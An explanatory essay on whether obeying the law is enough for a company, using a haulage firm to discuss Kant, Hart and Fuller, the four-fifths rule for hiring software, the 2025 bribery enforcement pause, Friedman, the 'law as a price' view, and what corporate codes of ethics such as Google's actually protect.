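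The law usually sets a fixed limit, even where the risk of harm rises gradually. In the European Union, lorry drivers may normally spend up to nine hours a day driving. A driver who stops after 8 hours and 59 minutes has complied, and one who stops two minutes later has not, though both are about equally tired. Inspectors need a fixed limit because drivers must know the rule in advance and the recorder in the cab must be able to show whether they broke it. But a dispatcher may then plan 8 hours and 55 minutes of driving into every shift. All of those shifts are lawful, and some will be much more dangerous than others, depending on the road, the weather and how the driver slept.

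Motive matters in ethics in a way that it usually doesn't in law. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant called an action's agreement with a law its "legality", whatever the person's reasons. The action has "morality" only if the person does it because it is a duty. These laws include moral ones, so legality in his sense is not quite the same as obeying statutes. A well-known example of his is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper acts correctly but, in Kant's view, earns no moral credit. The state can make people act but not act from duty, so a perfect compliance record could at most establish legality.

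John Stuart Mill disagreed about what this implies. In *Utilitarianism* he wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he hopes to be paid, and that his motive affects only what we should think of him. A director can care about motive for a practical reason without settling this dispute. A company that is honest only because fraud would lose it money has no reason to stay honest once fraud becomes profitable.

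Judges do ask about states of mind, such as whether someone intended to deceive, but the legal words for them can mislead. Holmes tells of a parson who preached, three centuries earlier, about a man who had helped to torture a saint and died in torment. The man was alive and in the congregation, and he sued. The judge told the jury that the parson wasn't liable because he had told the story without malice. By Holmes's time he could have lost, because "malice" in such cases had come to mean only that the statement was plainly likely to cause harm. A board that reads "malice" or "negligence" in a judgment should find out what the word meant in that court before drawing moral conclusions from it.

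On many matters there is no law. John Fletcher Moulton, an English judge who ran Britain's supply of explosives in the First World War, spoke about these in "Law and Manners", which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in 1924, after his death. Between what the law orders and what people may freely choose, he placed a domain of "obedience to the unenforceable", where nobody can compel us but we don't feel free to do as we like. *How an Expert in Blowing Things Up Decided He Had Seen Enough* (Worner, 2016) reprints long extracts from the speech.

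Moulton thought that this middle domain was under threat both from legislators who wanted to regulate everything and from people who treated whatever was unregulated as a matter of free choice. He also warned against supposing that a government may do a thing because it can. Company managers make the same mistake when a lawyer advises that "nothing prohibits this" and they hear "this is fine". The Christmas night runs belong to the middle domain, but Moulton offers little help in deciding about them beyond an appeal to duty, fairness, sympathy and taste. A dispatcher and a new driver may disagree about what those require.

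### What a law adds morally

Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958 about whether a rule needs some moral content to be law. They discussed a German woman who had reported her husband to the Nazi authorities for insulting Hitler. After the war she was tried for this and argued in her defence that his remarks had been illegal. Hart thought people should admit that the Nazi statutes had been law, and call them too wicked to obey. If they wanted to punish her, they should openly pass a retroactive statute and accept that this too involved some moral wrong. Fuller replied that a regime of secret and retroactive decrees, whose judges ignored even its own statutes, had lost much of what makes a set of rules law.

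Fuller later listed eight requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey, reasonably stable and rarely retroactive, and officials should apply them as announced. Hart answered that a ruler could meet all eight while pursuing evil ends, and compared them to a poisoner's standards for good poisoning. Fuller's requirements are still a useful check on a company's code. If the compliance office punishes drivers for something that was allowed when they did it, or applies the gift limit to drivers but never to directors, it treats people unfairly even if the rules are sensible.

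Hart's and Fuller's views have much the same practical result for a company. Hart's means asking the moral question about every law, and Fuller accepted that well-made rules can serve very different aims. But a law can still give people moral reasons they didn't have before, as the rule about which side of the road to drive on does. Much of the law also makes older moral duties enforceable. Counsel's *Law and Morality* points out that the principle of keeping promises underlies contract law, whereas Holmes thought the legal duty to keep a contract meant only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't.

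Another reason to obey the law is fairness to others who do. A haulage company that skips brake inspections saves money at the expense of competitors who pay for them. A third is that people disagree about what is safe or fair. A company that overrides a statute replaces a decision everybody had some say in with its own judgement, on a matter where it has money at stake. The rule may also reflect accidents the company's managers have never heard about.

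Some philosophers, notably A. John Simmons, deny that these reasons add up to a general duty to obey the law. A driver who stops at a red light in an empty desert, for example, seems to benefit no one. That is a fair point, but companies' decisions usually affect many people, and companies are poor judges of when to exempt themselves. The reasons for obeying were weakest under apartheid, when most people subject to the law had no vote on it and the law was meant to harm them.

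### A hiring tool that passes the four-fifths rule

The haulage company uses software to screen applicants for dispatcher jobs in the United States. This year 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software sends 400 of the men (40%) and 330 of the women (33%) to interview. The women's rate is 0.825 times the men's.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and other agencies adopted federal guidelines that contain a "four-fifths rule". If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure screens out one group more than another, whether or not anybody intended it. The software passes because the women's rate is 82.5% of the men's. But if women had been selected at the men's rate, 400 of them would have reached an interview, 70 more than did. The software would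 still have passed if only 320 women had reached an interview.

Passing the four-fifths rule settles much less than many software developers suppose. The agencies meant the ratio as a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and courts have generally refused to treat it as the legal test, according to Raghavan and Kim in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The first two rows below have the same ratio, but the gap in the second could easily be due to chance, while a gap at least as wide as the one in the first would appear by chance about once in a thousand times.

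| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 400 | 330 | 0.825 | Passes | No |
| 100 men, 100 women | 40 | 33 | 0.825 | Passes | Yes |
| 10 men, 10 women | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | Fails | Yes |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 450 | 330 | 0.73 | Fails | No |

The third row is Raghavan and Kim's example of a small firm, where hiring one more woman and one fewer man would turn the result against men. They also warn that developers who use such measures as targets can game them. In the last row, for example, a company could turn a failing result into a pass by rejecting 50 of the men at random, and no woman would be better off.

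Whether screening software is fair depends on what it measures. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. If a court finds adverse impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer of them.

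The software might mark people down for any break in employment longer than six months, and more of the women might have taken one to care for children or parents. If such breaks make no difference to how well people dispatch lorries, the women who took them lose interviews without good reason. So do the men who took them, but a comparison between the sexes will not count those men. Alternatively, the software might test whether applicants can plan a route within the legal driving hours, and more of the men might already have done that kind of work. The gap would then be easier to defend, though the company could still ask whether a two-day course would teach the skill. In either case, the figure of 70 does not identify particular women whom the company has wronged.

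In April 2025 President Trump directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on "disparate impact", the legal name for unintended discrimination of this kind, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The EEOC then planned to close, by the end of September, nearly all pending complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers could still sue on their own.

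In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, employers should be liable only where the evidence points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests are presumed to be job-related. The EEOC has since submitted its proposal to withdraw the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

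Congress has not repealed the disparate impact provision. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), from a law firm that advises employers, warns that liability will outlast the guidelines. Experts consulted for Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) also advised employers to keep checking their results. EEOC staff are unlikely to pursue such a case whatever the ratio, so the software's pass mark has lost most of its practical value with the agency, but the women who missed an interview are no better or worse off than before.

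The Office of Legal Counsel also makes a moral argument, that employers who fear a bad ratio will start choosing people by race or sex. Its main example is the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that the Office's opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in that case, which no other justice joined.

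The worry about quotas is serious. If the haulage company added points to every woman's score, it would be treating individual men worse for being men. But the worry has little force against a company that stops penalising anyone for career breaks because the breaks have nothing to do with the job. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, that change might still be unlawful if the company made it to alter the balance between groups, so here motive could decide the legal question too.

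### Bribery after the pause of 2025

Holmes's bad man might want to predict what a judge would decide if the case came to court, or how likely the case is to get there. The first prediction concerns legality and the second is part of legal risk. On 10 February 2025, President Trump changed the risk without changing the law. He ordered the Justice Department to stop opening investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception, and to review existing ones. He argued that excessive enforcement was handicapping American companies abroad. In June the department resumed enforcement with narrower priorities, including cartels, national security and harm to American competitors.

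Congress had not changed the statute, so a bribe that was a crime on 9 February was still a crime on 11 February. Only the expected penalty had changed. In an invented example, an American haulage company could win a port contract worth $5 million in profit by paying an official $200,000, and it expects a $30 million penalty if prosecuted. With a 10% chance of prosecution, the expected penalty is $3 million. With a 2% chance, it is $600,000. Even a company that cares only about the penalty should be wary of this calculation, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge. A later administration, or a prosecutor in another country, could bring charges over a payment made during the pause.

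Fuller would have thought that even people who favour lighter enforcement had reason to object here, because officials were no longer applying a public rule as announced. Companies that kept obeying it risked losing business to those that stopped.

The official at the port would still be selling a decision that belongs to the public, the port's users would still face higher charges or worse service, and an honest bidder would still lose. A company loses more by refusing to bribe when its rivals bribe freely. That is a good reason to press governments to enforce the law against everyone, but the company's disadvantage doesn't reduce the harm to the port's users. Compliance officers who had taught sales staff that bribery is dangerous had to revise that part of the course in 2025, but anything they had taught about whom bribery harms could stay the same.

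## Whether obeying the law is enough for a company

Suppose a haulage company pays no bribes, keeps to the driving limits and passes every brake inspection. It also sends 200 lorries through a village every night, because the bypass is longer and would cost an extra $6 million a year. No law forbids this, but the people who live along the road sleep badly. When they complain, the directors reply that the company obeys the law and owes them nothing more.

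### The case for stopping at the law

The best-known defence of the view that obeying the law is enough comes from the American economist Milton Friedman. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, he argued that executives work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, which is usually to make as much money as possible.

In the essay, Friedman also expected executives to follow society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", though people who cite it often leave this out. The essay ends with a slightly different limit from his earlier book *Capitalism and Freedom*, that companies must compete "without deception or fraud". Plenty of deception is legal, so Friedman asked companies to do more than obey the law.

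Friedman didn't say what he meant by ethical custom. If he meant whatever the trade normally does, it doesn't help the villagers, because every haulier uses their road, but if he meant what decent people would accept, the directors have to consider the noise. A textbook from Boise State University concludes that much of the difference between Friedman and his critics comes down to what ethics requires. That is partly right, but he also argued against executives who try to do more.

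Friedman's main argument is about who has the right to decide. An executive who spends $6 million on the bypass is spending money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman called this imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it. Voters can remove a government that taxes them badly, but they never elected the executive, who is trained to run lorries. Citizens also disagree about morals, so one director might want to spare the village, another to stop carrying beef and a third to refuse alcohol. Friedman thought people who had failed to persuade a majority were trying to get their way through companies instead.

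This is a strong argument against directors who use a company to promote causes that have little to do with its business, but it is weaker when the company itself does the harm. Nobody asked the villagers whether they would put up with the noise, so the company is also imposing a burden on people who had no say in it. In Friedman's ideal market, people benefit from taking part or can stay out. The villagers are not parties to the freight contracts, but they can't avoid the noise.

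Friedman also pointed out that shareholders can spend their own money on good causes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that avoiding a harm is often much cheaper than repairing it. One of their examples was a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings can't easily undo those sales by donating their dividends to a gun control campaign. Hart and Zingales proposed letting shareholders vote on such questions, which would also reduce the risk that executives impose their own morals.

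### The argument from competition

Friedman doubted that an executive could get away with being generous, since customers and employees can leave for companies that are "less scrupulous". Suppose the haulage company has revenue of $1 billion and a profit of $30 million. If it pays for the bypass itself, it loses a fifth of that profit. If it passes the cost on, its prices rise by 0.6%, and a rival that still uses the village road may win some of its contracts. The rival's lorries would then disturb the village just as much.

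Competition can put great pressure on a company to act unethically. Investment Executive, a Canadian newspaper for financial advisers, reported on a study of American hospitals after a 1988 rule change in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The change let hospitals add five or more percentage points to their profit margins by "upcoding", or recording patients under conditions that Medicare paid more for. The industry's margins were then below two points. Some of the upcoding amounted to fraud. Hospitals that coded honestly had to compete for nurses and equipment with hospitals that might have several times as much money to spare.

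The strength of the competition argument depends on how much prices would rise and how close a company's rivals are. A price rise of 0.6% would ruin few companies, and a company with no close rivals can hardly cite competition as a reason. Lynn Sharp Paine told strategy+business magazine around 2003 that when she began her research, many people said a company that took ethics too seriously could not compete. Later she was more likely to hear that ethics pays. She didn't accept that as a general rule either, since plenty of companies make a lot of money "through moral indifference".

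Where competitive pressure is real, it is a reason to want a rule that binds every competitor. If the haulage company's only worry is that its rivals will undercut it, it should welcome a council ban on night lorries in the village. A company that campaigns against the ban needs another reason, for example that the ban would delay deliveries to a hospital. Rival hauliers could also agree to use the bypass, but they would need legal advice first, because agreements between competitors can break competition law.

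### Law that comes late

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued against the idea that companies need only obey the law in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He argued that law mostly reacts to problems, and that a company's own chemists and engineers may know of a danger years before any legislator does. Until a law is passed, the company can do a great deal of damage, some of it permanent. Stone thought it dangerous to let managers believe they had no responsibilities in the meantime.

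A later case fits his argument. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in tap water near its plant in West Virginia. The United States did not set a binding national limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024. For forty years, a manager who checked the water only against binding national limits would have found no limit for PFOA. The law did require companies to report serious chemical risks, and in 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to do so.

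Stone also complained that lawmakers depend on companies for much of what they know, and that companies help to write the rules that govern them. The second complaint weakens Friedman's argument about legitimacy. If the haulage company has lobbied the council to drop the night ban, it can't claim to be deferring to the citizens' decision when it obeys the remaining rules. Kovvali and Strine (2023) similarly argue in *The Win-Win That Wasn't* that it was a mistake in the United States to let companies serve the stock market and leave everything else to other institutions, because investors used the arrangement to shift political power to themselves.

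Stone also thought that legal penalties work badly inside large companies. Hirschtick (1976), a law professor who reviewed the book, sets out the reasons. A division that has to meet its own profit target may keep bad news from head office, to protect or please superiors. Courts then struggle to find anyone who knew enough to be held responsible. A fine falls on the company and its shareholders, seldom on the managers who made the decision. If managers are held liable, insurance or the company may cover the cost.

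For these reasons, Stone wanted to change how companies make decisions. He proposed that they study the likely effects of important actions in advance, and that a federal commission appoint public directors to the boards of the largest companies (262 on the figures he used). These are mostly legal requirements, so he was largely proposing a different kind of law to address the limits of law. Supporters of the law-only view could fairly reply that slow legislatures should be made faster. Stone's case is hardest to answer when only the company knows about a danger, because a faster legislature wouldn't help.

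### Gaps that good regulation would close

Stone left managers to decide what responsibility means. The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath offered a narrower answer in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), starting from the same defence of markets as Friedman. Society lets companies pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, leads to "Pareto efficiency", a state in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Among other things, buyers must know what they are getting, companies must bear the costs they cause, and no seller can have the power to dictate prices.

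When markets fail, a company can make money without creating anything of value. Regulators try to prevent this, but they miss some cases, and some rules would cost too much to enforce. Under Joseph Heath's "market failures approach", companies should not profit from these gaps by pushing costs onto outsiders, exploiting customers' ignorance or keeping rivals out of the market, even when that is legal. They also should not oppose regulation that would correct market failures.

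Under this approach, the hospitals should not have upcoded, even where the rules allowed it, because a well-designed payment system would not have rewarded them for it. The haulage company should count the villagers' lost sleep as one of its costs. If soundproofing the houses for a one-off $2 million would work just as well as taking the bypass, it would be better to pay for that.

Heath's approach largely avoids the objection about unelected managers, because a manager who follows it shares the aim that regulators already have rather than imposing a private morality. It doesn't support the director who wants to stop carrying beef, unless the beef trade harms outsiders in ways its prices don't cover. In a review of Heath's book, the philosopher Jason Brennan called the approach perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics.

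Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022), argue that companies could follow Joseph Heath's market failures approach, which bases their ethical duties on market efficiency, and still do significant harm, even in perfectly competitive markets. For instance, a dispatcher who gives the newest driver every Christmas night run may be acting efficiently, since a different rota would only move the burden to someone else, but this does little to settle whether the rota is fair.

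Real markets also have many failures at once, and correcting one can make another worse. Suppose the haulage company has no rivals in its region and overcharges. Its high prices keep some freight off the roads, so if it cut them to competitive levels, more lorries would pass through the village. Steinberg (2017) argues that Heath's approach therefore doesn't apply in a non-ideal world. Endörfer and Larue argue that the approach is too demanding of companies if efficiency is still the aim, and not demanding enough if it isn't.

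These are good objections to efficiency as a complete account of what companies owe, but they matter less when a manager faces a clear case. If a company sells used lorries and knows that the brakes on one model fail early, the state of other markets gives it no reason to hide this from buyers.

The view that a company need only obey the law works better in some cases than in others. It works badly when a company keeps quiet about faulty brakes, because nobody else knows about them, the buyers can't protect themselves, and hardly anyone would defend the silence. It works well for a company that carries beef, because everybody knows about the trade, citizens have long argued about eating meat, and legislators could ban it if enough voters wanted that. A company whose lorries disturb a village is somewhere in between. The council knows about the noise and could act, so its decision to allow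 the lorries deserves some respect, but only if it heard the villagers as well as the company.

### The law as a price

Friedman took it for granted that companies would obey the law. Two law professors at the University of Chicago, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, questioned this in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), an article about companies that sue under competition law to fight off a takeover. They wrote that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". They made an exception for laws against violence and other acts that people think wrong in themselves, but treated the penalty for breaking other laws as the price of the conduct.

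Suppose the haulage company could save $10 million by skipping brake inspections that the regulations require. With a 10% chance of being caught and a fine of $50 million, the expected fine is $5 million. Skipping the inspections gains the company $5 million on average, so a manager who follows the price view skips them. Inspecting would be cheaper if the agency caught more than 20% of offenders or raised the fine above $100 million.

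| Situation | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | Expected profit from the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The agency loses half its inspectors | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| The fine only takes back the gain | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| The fine allows for $30 million of harm and for the low chance of detection | 10% | $300 million | $30 million | A loss of $20 million |
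| A compliance programme raises detection but cuts the fine by 60% | 15% | $20 million | $3 million | $7 million, less the cost of the programme |

Comparing only the fine with the profit from breaking a rule leaves out lawsuits by accident victims, lost customers and prison for managers. Any of these could make the violation not worth it, but the manager would still be deciding by weighing gains against losses. A company that decides this way treats every rule as optional, including those it now follows. When enforcement weakens, as it did for bribery in 2025, the company stops obeying some of them. Its compliance officer's job is to estimate costs, and the company would judge its compliance programme by whether the programme costs less than the fines it prevents.

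The price view is most convincing when the fine is set correctly and the harm is small. Critics of the view often use the example of a double-parked delivery van. Mokhiber's *Rotten to the Core* describes a driver who pays a $20 fine and carries on. If $20 covers the delay to other motorists and the driver always gets a ticket, it is hard to see much wrong with this. More generally, if the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, as with the table's $300 million, a company will break the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses.

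Fines are rarely set that way. Stone expected lawmakers to lean towards fines that take back a company's gain, which leaves lawbreaking very profitable when most offenders escape. A fine of $300 million might also bankrupt a company that earns $30 million a year, and its shareholders would lose only what they had invested. The calculation also needs a dollar figure for the people killed by lorries with bad brakes, and nobody asked those people whether they would accept it.

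Cynthia Williams, an American law professor, criticised the view at length in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998). Some economists defend "efficient breach" of contract, in which one side breaks a deal and pays damages because it has found a better use for the goods. Williams objected to extending this idea from private contracts to public law. The other party to a contract agreed to it and receives the damages, whereas the motorists in the brake case never made a deal with the haulage company, and the fine goes to the government.

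In 1984 the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. People seem to react differently to the two. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres in Haifa start fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. The parents had apparently come to see the fine as payment for a service. They were private individuals facing small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large companies would behave, but it suggests that people may break a rule more often once they stop thinking of it as an obligation.

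### What has been argued since 2020

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) examines whether fines and compliance programmes can deter companies that treat the law as a price. It uses a mathematical model of a company whose manager divides effort between a useful activity and a harmful but profitable one. The company sets the manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. When the government raises the fines, the company can adjust the pay so that the manager has as much reason to do harm as before. Fining the manager personally may not help either, because the company can offer the manager insurance or a larger stake in its shares.

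Their results on compliance programmes are harder to reconcile with the policies that built the industry. If a programme earns a large enough discount, it can make misconduct more profitable even though it makes detection more likely. The last row of the table shows this with a 60% cut, which is what the programme credit was worth in the haulage company's overcharging case. Prosecutors' leniency probably matters more than that credit. Admati and colleagues cite a 2026 policy under which federal prosecutors in Manhattan may choose not to prosecute or fine a company that reports its own fraud, even if senior leaders took part, provided it makes reasonable efforts to compensate the victims.

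The model assumes that enforcement is too weak and that companies care only about profit, so it shows what can happen, not how often it does. Some evidence suggests these assumptions are plausible. The paper cites one estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected, and another that the biggest violations of the US Clean Air Act remain profitable after the fines. But a discount creates no new temptation for a company whose managers would refuse to skip brake inspections anyway. The danger is greatest in companies whose managers already think as Easterbrook and Fischel recommended.

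Courts in Delaware, where about half of listed American companies are incorporated, have rejected that way of thinking. Besides the duty to monitor that *Caremark* established, directors there have a duty not to break the law deliberately, even if doing so makes the company money. Leo Strine, the judge who later wrote with Kovvali, said in a 2011 case that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The case concerned a mining company whose safety violations led to an explosion that killed 29 miners. According to BC Law Magazine, Kent Greenfield of Boston College argued in 2001 that companies have no power to break the law at all, because states charter them only for lawful purposes.

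Companies can choose where to incorporate, regardless of where they operate. Moon (2026), in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, argues that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have made the duty to obey the law much weaker. Both still formally forbid deliberate lawbreaking, but shareholders there can't sue directors for failing to watch for it, and they have trouble getting evidence that directors took part. In Nevada, generally only owners of at least 15% of a private company may inspect its records, and a listed company can refuse any inspection. In Delaware, by contrast, shareholders had 660,000 pages of internal documents before suing Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, though the state narrowed its inspection rights in 2025. X, formerly Twitter, moved its incorporation to Nevada in 2023, and the brain-implant company Neuralink did the same in 2024.

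Moon accepts that some lawbreaking has done good by showing that a law was out of date, and he doesn't want directors punished for every offence by an employee. He proposes that prosecutors and regulators look harder at companies incorporated in places with weak legal duties. Incorporating there seems a reasonable ground for asking questions, but a company may move for many reasons, including lower fees or a quarrel with a judge, so its choice of state is poor evidence of how its managers would behave.

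## Whose interests the rules in a code of ethics protect

A company's code of ethics is better evidence of what its managers care about than the state where it chooses to incorporate. But many of the rules in a code have little to do with ethics. A reader can find out how much of a code does by asking whom each rule protects.

A rule in a code of ethics restates law if some law would require the same conduct without it. Other rules can be classified by who is worse off when an employee breaks them. If the company loses money, secrets or working time, the rule protects the company from its own staff. If the main damage is that customers, journalists or officials think less of the company, the rule protects its reputation. If the breach harms customers, neighbours or other outsiders in a way that no law forbids, the rule is a duty to outsiders beyond the law.

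The haulage company could have a rule of each type:

| Class | Rule | Who is worse off if a driver breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Restates law | Stop after nine hours at the wheel | Other people on the road, and the driver |
| Protects the company from its staff | Claim only for meals with a receipt | The company |
| Protects its reputation | Do not post photographs of accidents while in uniform | The company's public image |
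| Duty to outsiders beyond the law | Take the bypass at night, although the village road is legal | The people who live along the village road |

Many rules serve several purposes. The best guide to whose interests a rule protects is the reason the company gives for it or, if the company gives none, who would most likely be harmed if someone broke it. Rules that protect employees from each other are hard to classify, because colleagues are neither the company nor outsiders, but employment law covers most of these rules.

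### Sorting Google's code

Google's public Code of Conduct is better known than most for its moral language. The 2024 version has 37 numbered subsections under seven headings.

| Heading | Restates law | Protects the company from staff | Protects reputation | Duty to outsiders | Fits none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Our Users | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Support and Respect Each Other | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
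| Avoid Conflicts of Interest | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserve Confidentiality | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Protect Google's Assets | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensure Financial Integrity and Responsibility | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obey the Law | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Nearly half of the subsections in Google's code of conduct protect the company from its own employees, with rules on matters such as outside jobs, inventions, laptops, office badges and who may sign a contract. Another third restate the law. All four duties to outsiders concern users and come under the first heading. One subsection, on bringing dogs to the office, fits none of these groups.

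Several of these choices are debatable. In the "Integrity" subsection, Google asks employees to earn users' trust, which sounds like a duty to users, but the reason it gives is that its reputation for trustworthiness is its most valuable asset. The subsections on usefulness and on answering users' feedback count here as duties to outsiders, though any seller that wants to keep its customers would follow them.

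The subsection on privacy, security and freedom of expression is the hardest to classify. Much of it repeats what data protection laws require, but Google also promises to follow international standards on users' rights when governments ask it for personal information or want content taken down. This duty is the most likely in the document to work against Google's interests, so the whole subsection counts as a duty to outsiders.

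A strict reader could treat the privacy subsection as law and the ones on usefulness and feedback as good business. The only duty to outsiders left would be to tell someone in the company when users aren't being well served. A generous reader could add the integrity subsection, the ban on using inside access to gain an advantage over ordinary users, and the two subsections on respecting other companies' secrets, for a total of eight. Even then, nearly four-fifths of the subsections would serve other purposes.

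The count gives the dog policy as much weight as the ban on bribery. It leaves out duties that Google sets in other documents, such as its code for suppliers, and the code's unnumbered last line, an instruction to employees not to be evil and to speak up if they think something isn't right. That line is morally broader than the rest of the document, but an investigator would struggle to apply it to a particular case.

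### What other companies' codes contain

Older codes had the same emphasis as Google's. Cressey and Moore's *Managerial Values and Corporate Codes of Ethics* (1983) examined 119 American codes, most of them from the mid-1970s, and found more attention to unethical conduct that would lower a company's profits than to similar conduct that might raise them. Later in the 1980s, Marilynn Mathews studied the codes of 202 American companies and found that they dealt less often with consumers and the general public than with conduct on behalf of the firm or against it.

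In *Changes in the contents of corporate codes of ethics*, Singh (2015) compared 75 Canadian codes from 1992 with 80 from 2012. Both times, he asked the country's 500 largest companies for their codes and checked each code for the same 59 items.

| Subject | Codes mentioning it, 1992 | Codes mentioning it, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | 95% | 95% |
| Accepting bribes, kickbacks or gifts | 83% | 95% |
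| Giving bribes, kickbacks or gifts | 67% | 78% |
| The company's good reputation | 51% | 89% |
| The environment | 21% | 54% |
| Product safety | 12% | 41% |
| Relations with consumers | 33% | 15% |

Codes were more likely to mention taking a bribe, which usually cheats the employer, than giving one, which may win the employer business. On average, 84% of the 2012 codes mentioned each item about conduct against the firm, compared with 60% for items about conduct on its behalf. The gap had narrowed only slightly since 1992, even though codes had come to cover many more subjects.

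Singh's categories don't match the four classes exactly, since conduct on the company's behalf includes bribery and other things the law already forbids. He also recorded whether a code mentioned a subject, not what it required. Most companies never sent him a usable code, so his sample may not be typical.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Business codes of multinational firms* (Kaptein, 2013; first published in 2004), which found codes at 52.5% of the 200 largest companies in the world. Of those codes, 67% covered the quality of products and services and 56% the environment, compared with 52% for conflicts of interest and 45% for fraud. The sample included companies from many countries, and Kaptein counted general statements of what a company owes to its stakeholders as codes. In North America, where law and sentencing credits shaped many programmes, codes may have leaned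 more towards policing employees. That would explain some of the difference between the studies, but they also used different lists of subjects.

James Otteson and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame compared the 2008 and 2019 codes of 350 large American companies and found that the average length had grown by 29%, or about 1,760 words (Roddel, 2023, *Firms address corporate scandal with lengthy codes of ethics, study shows*). Words such as "slavery", "sustainability" and "bullying" became much more common. Otteson suspects that companies added some of this text to protect themselves against future accusations. If so, a paragraph about slavery in the supply chain may belong with the rules that protect reputation, unless the company also tells its buyers what to do when they find a supplier using forced labour.

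The core subjects of the codes have not changed. LRN, a company that sells compliance training and software, reviewed 194 codes in 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *A Report on Codes of Conduct*. LRN found that 96% covered conflicts of interest and slightly more covered bribery and corruption. Only 30% gave employees realistic scenarios to work through, according to LRN's *2025 Code of Conduct Report* (2025). Such scenarios require a company to show how it would choose between a customer's interest and its own.

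Companies also copy each other's codes. Singh cites a study that found large American companies' codes had an average of 8.4% of their text in common with others, compared with 16.6% at small companies. Copying is harmless in a rule on insider trading, since the law is the same for everyone, but it is more of a problem in a statement of values, because a sentence that could go into any company's code is poor evidence about the company that published it.

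### Rules that restate the law

A compliance officer could reasonably object that this way of sorting undervalues the rules that restate law. Laws against bribery protect the users of a port, competition law protects customers from fixed prices, and limits on driving hours protect everyone on the road. A company can also delete a voluntary duty whenever it becomes expensive, but it can't repeal a statute, so the legal rules may be the most valuable part of a code for outsiders.

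That is right, so a high count in the legal class is not a sign of bad faith. Mathews, quoted by Singh, made the related point that a company can enforce legal rules with penalties, but "one doesn't 'enforce' the Golden Rule". If employees can lose their jobs for breaking a code, there is some reason to fill it with rules definite enough to enforce.

Still, companies can restate the same law in very different ways. Google tells its employees not to bribe "anybody, anytime, for any reason". Read literally, that goes further than American law, because it also rules out the small payments to speed up customs forms that the US statute exempts. On other people's intellectual property, though, Google cites legal risk, warning that misuse could bring fines for the company and the employee. A reader should check whether the company explains who gets hurt, and whether the rule still applies where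 the local law is weaker.

There is also some evidence that companies take the legal parts of their codes seriously. A study of codes by Olga Bogachek, Francesco Grossetti and Miles Gietzmann, summarised by Bocconi University, found that anti-corruption language was suitably strong for the risks companies faced. Companies at higher risk also tended to stress external audits. The study compared the codes' wording with risk, though, and a company with a strongly worded code may still pay bribes.

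### Enron's waivers

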